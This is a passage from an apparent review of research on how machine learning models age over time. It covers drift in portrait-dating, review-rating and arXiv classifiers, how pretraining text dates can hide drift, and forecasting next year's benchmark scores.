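| Frozen encoders | 7.9 to 10.4 | 21.4 | 67.2 | −4.4 | 70.6 |

For models trained up to 1944, the frozen encoders lost the most and the CNNs lost less, the reverse of their order in the whole matrix. This is only one cutoff, but it has many later years to test on. For models trained up to 1978, all five families did better on later portraits than on those from 1978, which again suggests that the 1978 portraits were unusually hard.

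The CNNs and ResNets were also the most accurate families on later portraits at both cutoffs. Over the whole matrix, the largest CNN averaged 79.0% on future years, compared with 62.3% for the smallest MLP and 57.9% for the steadiest frozen encoder, DINOv3. Guessing is right about 50% of the time, so a weak model has little accuracy to lose. The largest CNN lost about 32% of its advantage over guessing, the smallest MLP 37% and DINOv3 50%.

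Holzinger and Colletti also report that the networks' curves cross at the longest intervals, with every model ending near 50%. But only models trained on the earliest portraits can be tested on portraits taken 80 years later, because the collection ends in 2013. The first of these models, trained on 1905 alone, had so few test portraits that their reported scores came in steps of 10 points. Their accuracy on later portraits was near 50% because they had learned almost nothing.

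Size also complicates the comparison. The medium MLP lost 12.7 points, slightly more than the smallest CNN's 12.3, so the smallest MLP's slow ageing isn't typical of MLPs. The smallest MLP, CNN and ResNet lost less than their larger versions, but the largest ViT lost less than the two smaller ones. Holzinger and Colletti acknowledge that their experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of network type from that of capacity.

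The frozen encoders' weak results shouldn't count against pretraining in general. In the LoTiC experiments, DINOv2 with small trainable adapters and ordinary training scored 86% to 88% on portraits from after 1969, so freezing the encoder may have limited its accuracy here.

### Reviews and scientific papers

Holzinger and Colletti repeated the comparison on 300,000 Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023. Each network predicted a review's star rating from its text and was scored by squared error, with the five ratings weighted equally. For a network that averaged the word features and ignored their order, the error rose by 0.075 to 0.089, depending on the network's size. It rose by 0.106 to 0.128 for recurrent networks, which process a review word by word, and by only 0.043 for DeBERTa-v3, a frozen language encoder.

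The steadiest model wasn't the most accurate. A small transformer had the lowest average error on future reviews, at 0.776, compared with 0.849 for DeBERTa-v3. The recurrent networks had higher error on later reviews than the networks that ignored word order in only one case, when trained on just the first half of 2014 (1.101 against 0.993). By the 2017 cutoff, their error was lower, at 0.794 against 0.817. A team with several years of reviews would have had no reason to choose a less accurate model for its stability.

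The arXiv task was to sort titles and abstracts from 2000 to 2025 into seven subject categories. The networks trained for the task lost between 2.7 and 3.4 points of AUC, with no clear difference between families, partly because all received the same frozen RoBERTa features. DeBERTa-v3 lost 6.5 points, the second-largest loss of any model, though it had been the steadiest on reviews. How fast a network ages seems to depend on the task as well as its design.

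### How pretraining can hide drift

When a benchmark uses a pretrained model, the time cutoff usually applies only to the labelled data. The HuffPost classifier, for example, learned from labels up to 2015 but started from DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, whose pretraining text extends to 2018 according to *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023). It could therefore have learned about people and products from the test years before seeing any labelled headline. A classifier built in 2015 couldn't have started from DistilBERT and might have lost more accuracy.

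Longpre and colleagues tested how much the date of the pretraining text matters. They built versions of a standard web-text collection from crawls made in different years and pretrained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each. For five dated tasks from Luu and colleagues' study, they fine-tuned the models on the same labelled data and tested them on the same examples, so any consistent difference between the models came from pretraining.

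Models performed worse when the test data was older or newer than the pretraining text, and fine-tuning didn't remove the drop. The effect was stronger in the larger of the two model sizes tested. This complicates comparisons between old and new models, because a benchmark from 2022 favours models pretrained on text from around that year.

Other evidence is less clear. *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models* (2024) compared models whose pretraining text covered the test period with models whose text did not, and measured how much each group gained on social media tasks from labelled data from that period. If pretraining on the test period hid the drift, the first group should have gained less.

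Their average relative gain on topic classification was 2.0, compared with 0.6 for the other models. The gains were closer on finding names in text (3.5 compared with 3.8) and on working out what the names refer to (2.1 compared with 1.9). This comparison is weaker than the controlled one by Longpre and colleagues because the models differed in more than the date of their text.

The two studies' findings are compatible. Pretraining on recent text can teach a model new names and new uses of words, but not that a news site has reorganized its sections or that more tweets now come from one party. Such pretraining should therefore have the largest effect where covariate shift dominates. Agarwal and Nenkova also cite work by Röttger and Pierrehumbert in which large changes in how well a model predicted text led to only small changes in classification performance.

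Agarwal and Nenkova think it unlikely that their pretrained models held up well because the pretraining text overlapped with the test years, and they ran two sets of experiments to check. They leave open how a mismatch between pretraining text and task data affects performance, but suggest that a large mismatch might make a pretrained model age faster, as a model that starts from random values does.

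### What dated pretraining would show

Researchers could measure the hidden drift by controlling the dates of both the pretraining text and the labels. For the headlines, this would take four models of the same design, all tested on held-out headlines from 2016 to 2018:

| Pretraining text up to | Labelled headlines from | What the score would measure |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2012–2015 | What a team could have achieved at the end of 2015 |
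| 2018 | 2012–2015 | What the present benchmark measures |
| 2015 | 2016–2018 | The benefit of new labels without new pretraining |
| 2018 | 2016–2018 | An oracle with recent text and labels |

The difference between the first two rows is the drift that pretraining hides. All models should be trained on the same amount of text and the same number of labels, so that newer models don't also have more training data.

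Suitable models are starting to appear, mainly because of a similar problem in finance. A language model that predicts past share prices may have memorized what happened next, which researchers call lookahead bias. *DatedGPT* (2026) addresses this with a series of models whose training data is cut off at yearly intervals. Its general evaluation uses benchmarks such as HellaSwag and MMLU, which test overall ability rather than how performance changes with the date of the data.

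*NoLBERT* (2025) pretrains only on text from 1976 to 1995 and validates on text from 1996. The paper explains that a model trained on a century of text can also mix word meanings from different periods. In the early 1900s, for example, "running a program" meant organizing an event. In drift research, a model limited like NoLBERT would show how much of a later drop in score comes from usage missing from its pretraining text.

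### Forecasting next year's score

A team choosing a model needs to know how it will perform on future data. Thomas and colleagues studied whether past scores can predict this. They tested 13 open-weight language models from four families, plus six of the same models with step-by-step reasoning switched on, for a total of 19. The 12 datasets had dated entries and included patents, court decisions, medical articles, software vulnerabilities and Wild-Time's arXiv titles. For each model and dataset, they predicted the next score from earlier scores.

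The usual practice is to report one average over the whole benchmark, whatever the dates of its examples. The researchers compared this with using only the latest score and with several forecasting methods, including Chronos-2, a pretrained model for forecasting series of numbers. The table gives the average error on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Forecast | Error for next year | Error for next month |
|---|---|---|
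| Average of all past scores | 3.08 | 2.16 |
| Straight-line trend | 2.76 | 1.53 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.09 | 1.37 |
| Latest score | 2.00 | 1.74 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.94 | 1.34 |

For yearly forecasts, using the latest year's score instead of the average of all years reduced the error by 35%. Chronos-2 improved on that only slightly, and a straight-line trend was worse than the latest score, much as extrapolating a network's parameters was worse than keeping the latest model. For monthly forecasts, exponential smoothing and Chronos-2 did clearly better than the latest score, probably because a single month has fewer examples and more random variation.

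The average can also lead to the wrong choice of model. On the arXiv titles, Llama 3.1 70B was the choice based on the average in all 11 years the researchers forecast, but Qwen3 32B with reasoning switched on was the best model in ten of them. The average still reflected older titles, on which Llama had done better.

However, a more accurate forecast doesn't always lead to a better choice of model. For monthly scores, forecasting with the latest score gave a 20% lower error than forecasting with the average, but picked the best model less often. Much of the error was common to all 19 models, as would happen if one month's examples were unusually hard for every model. Without this shared error, the improvement was only 3%. A team needs to predict the shared changes to know whether a model will meet a required standard, but not to choose the best model.

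Most of these tests don't show how a deployed model ages, because many of the examples are older than the models. LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems published between 2023 and 2025, allows a stricter check. When the test was restricted to months after each model's training cutoff, the latest score had 49% less error than the average. The reduction was 39% when the earlier scores also had to come from after the cutoff.

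### Past and future are not symmetrical

In the experiment with one language model per year of web text, Thomas and colleagues found a larger loss when the test year came after the training year than when it came before. One likely reason is that later text also covers earlier events, while text from 2014 can't contain anything about events that first happened in 2020. Some of the asymmetry could also come from the change in Common Crawl's coverage in 2017, when the number of sites doubled in one of the three collections and tripled in the other two. A model trained on the wider range of sites would be better prepared for the narrower range than a model trained on the narrower range would be for the wider one.

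Recent training data help more in some fields than in others. Thomas and colleagues compared pretraining on all web text up to a given year with pretraining on only the last five years. The recent text usually gave better predictions of the next year's general web text and medical articles, but had no clear advantage on arXiv papers. Testing both models on the latest year's data from the relevant field identified the better one 97% of the time. For general web text, testing on five-year-old data did so only 51% of the time, about the same as chance.

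Recency mattered more consistently when labels were limited. The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a fixed number of labelled examples to identify the type of flaw behind a software vulnerability. Taking those examples only from the year just before the test year, instead of from all earlier years, raised accuracy by 2.6 points on average and improved it in all 20 combinations of test year and number of examples.
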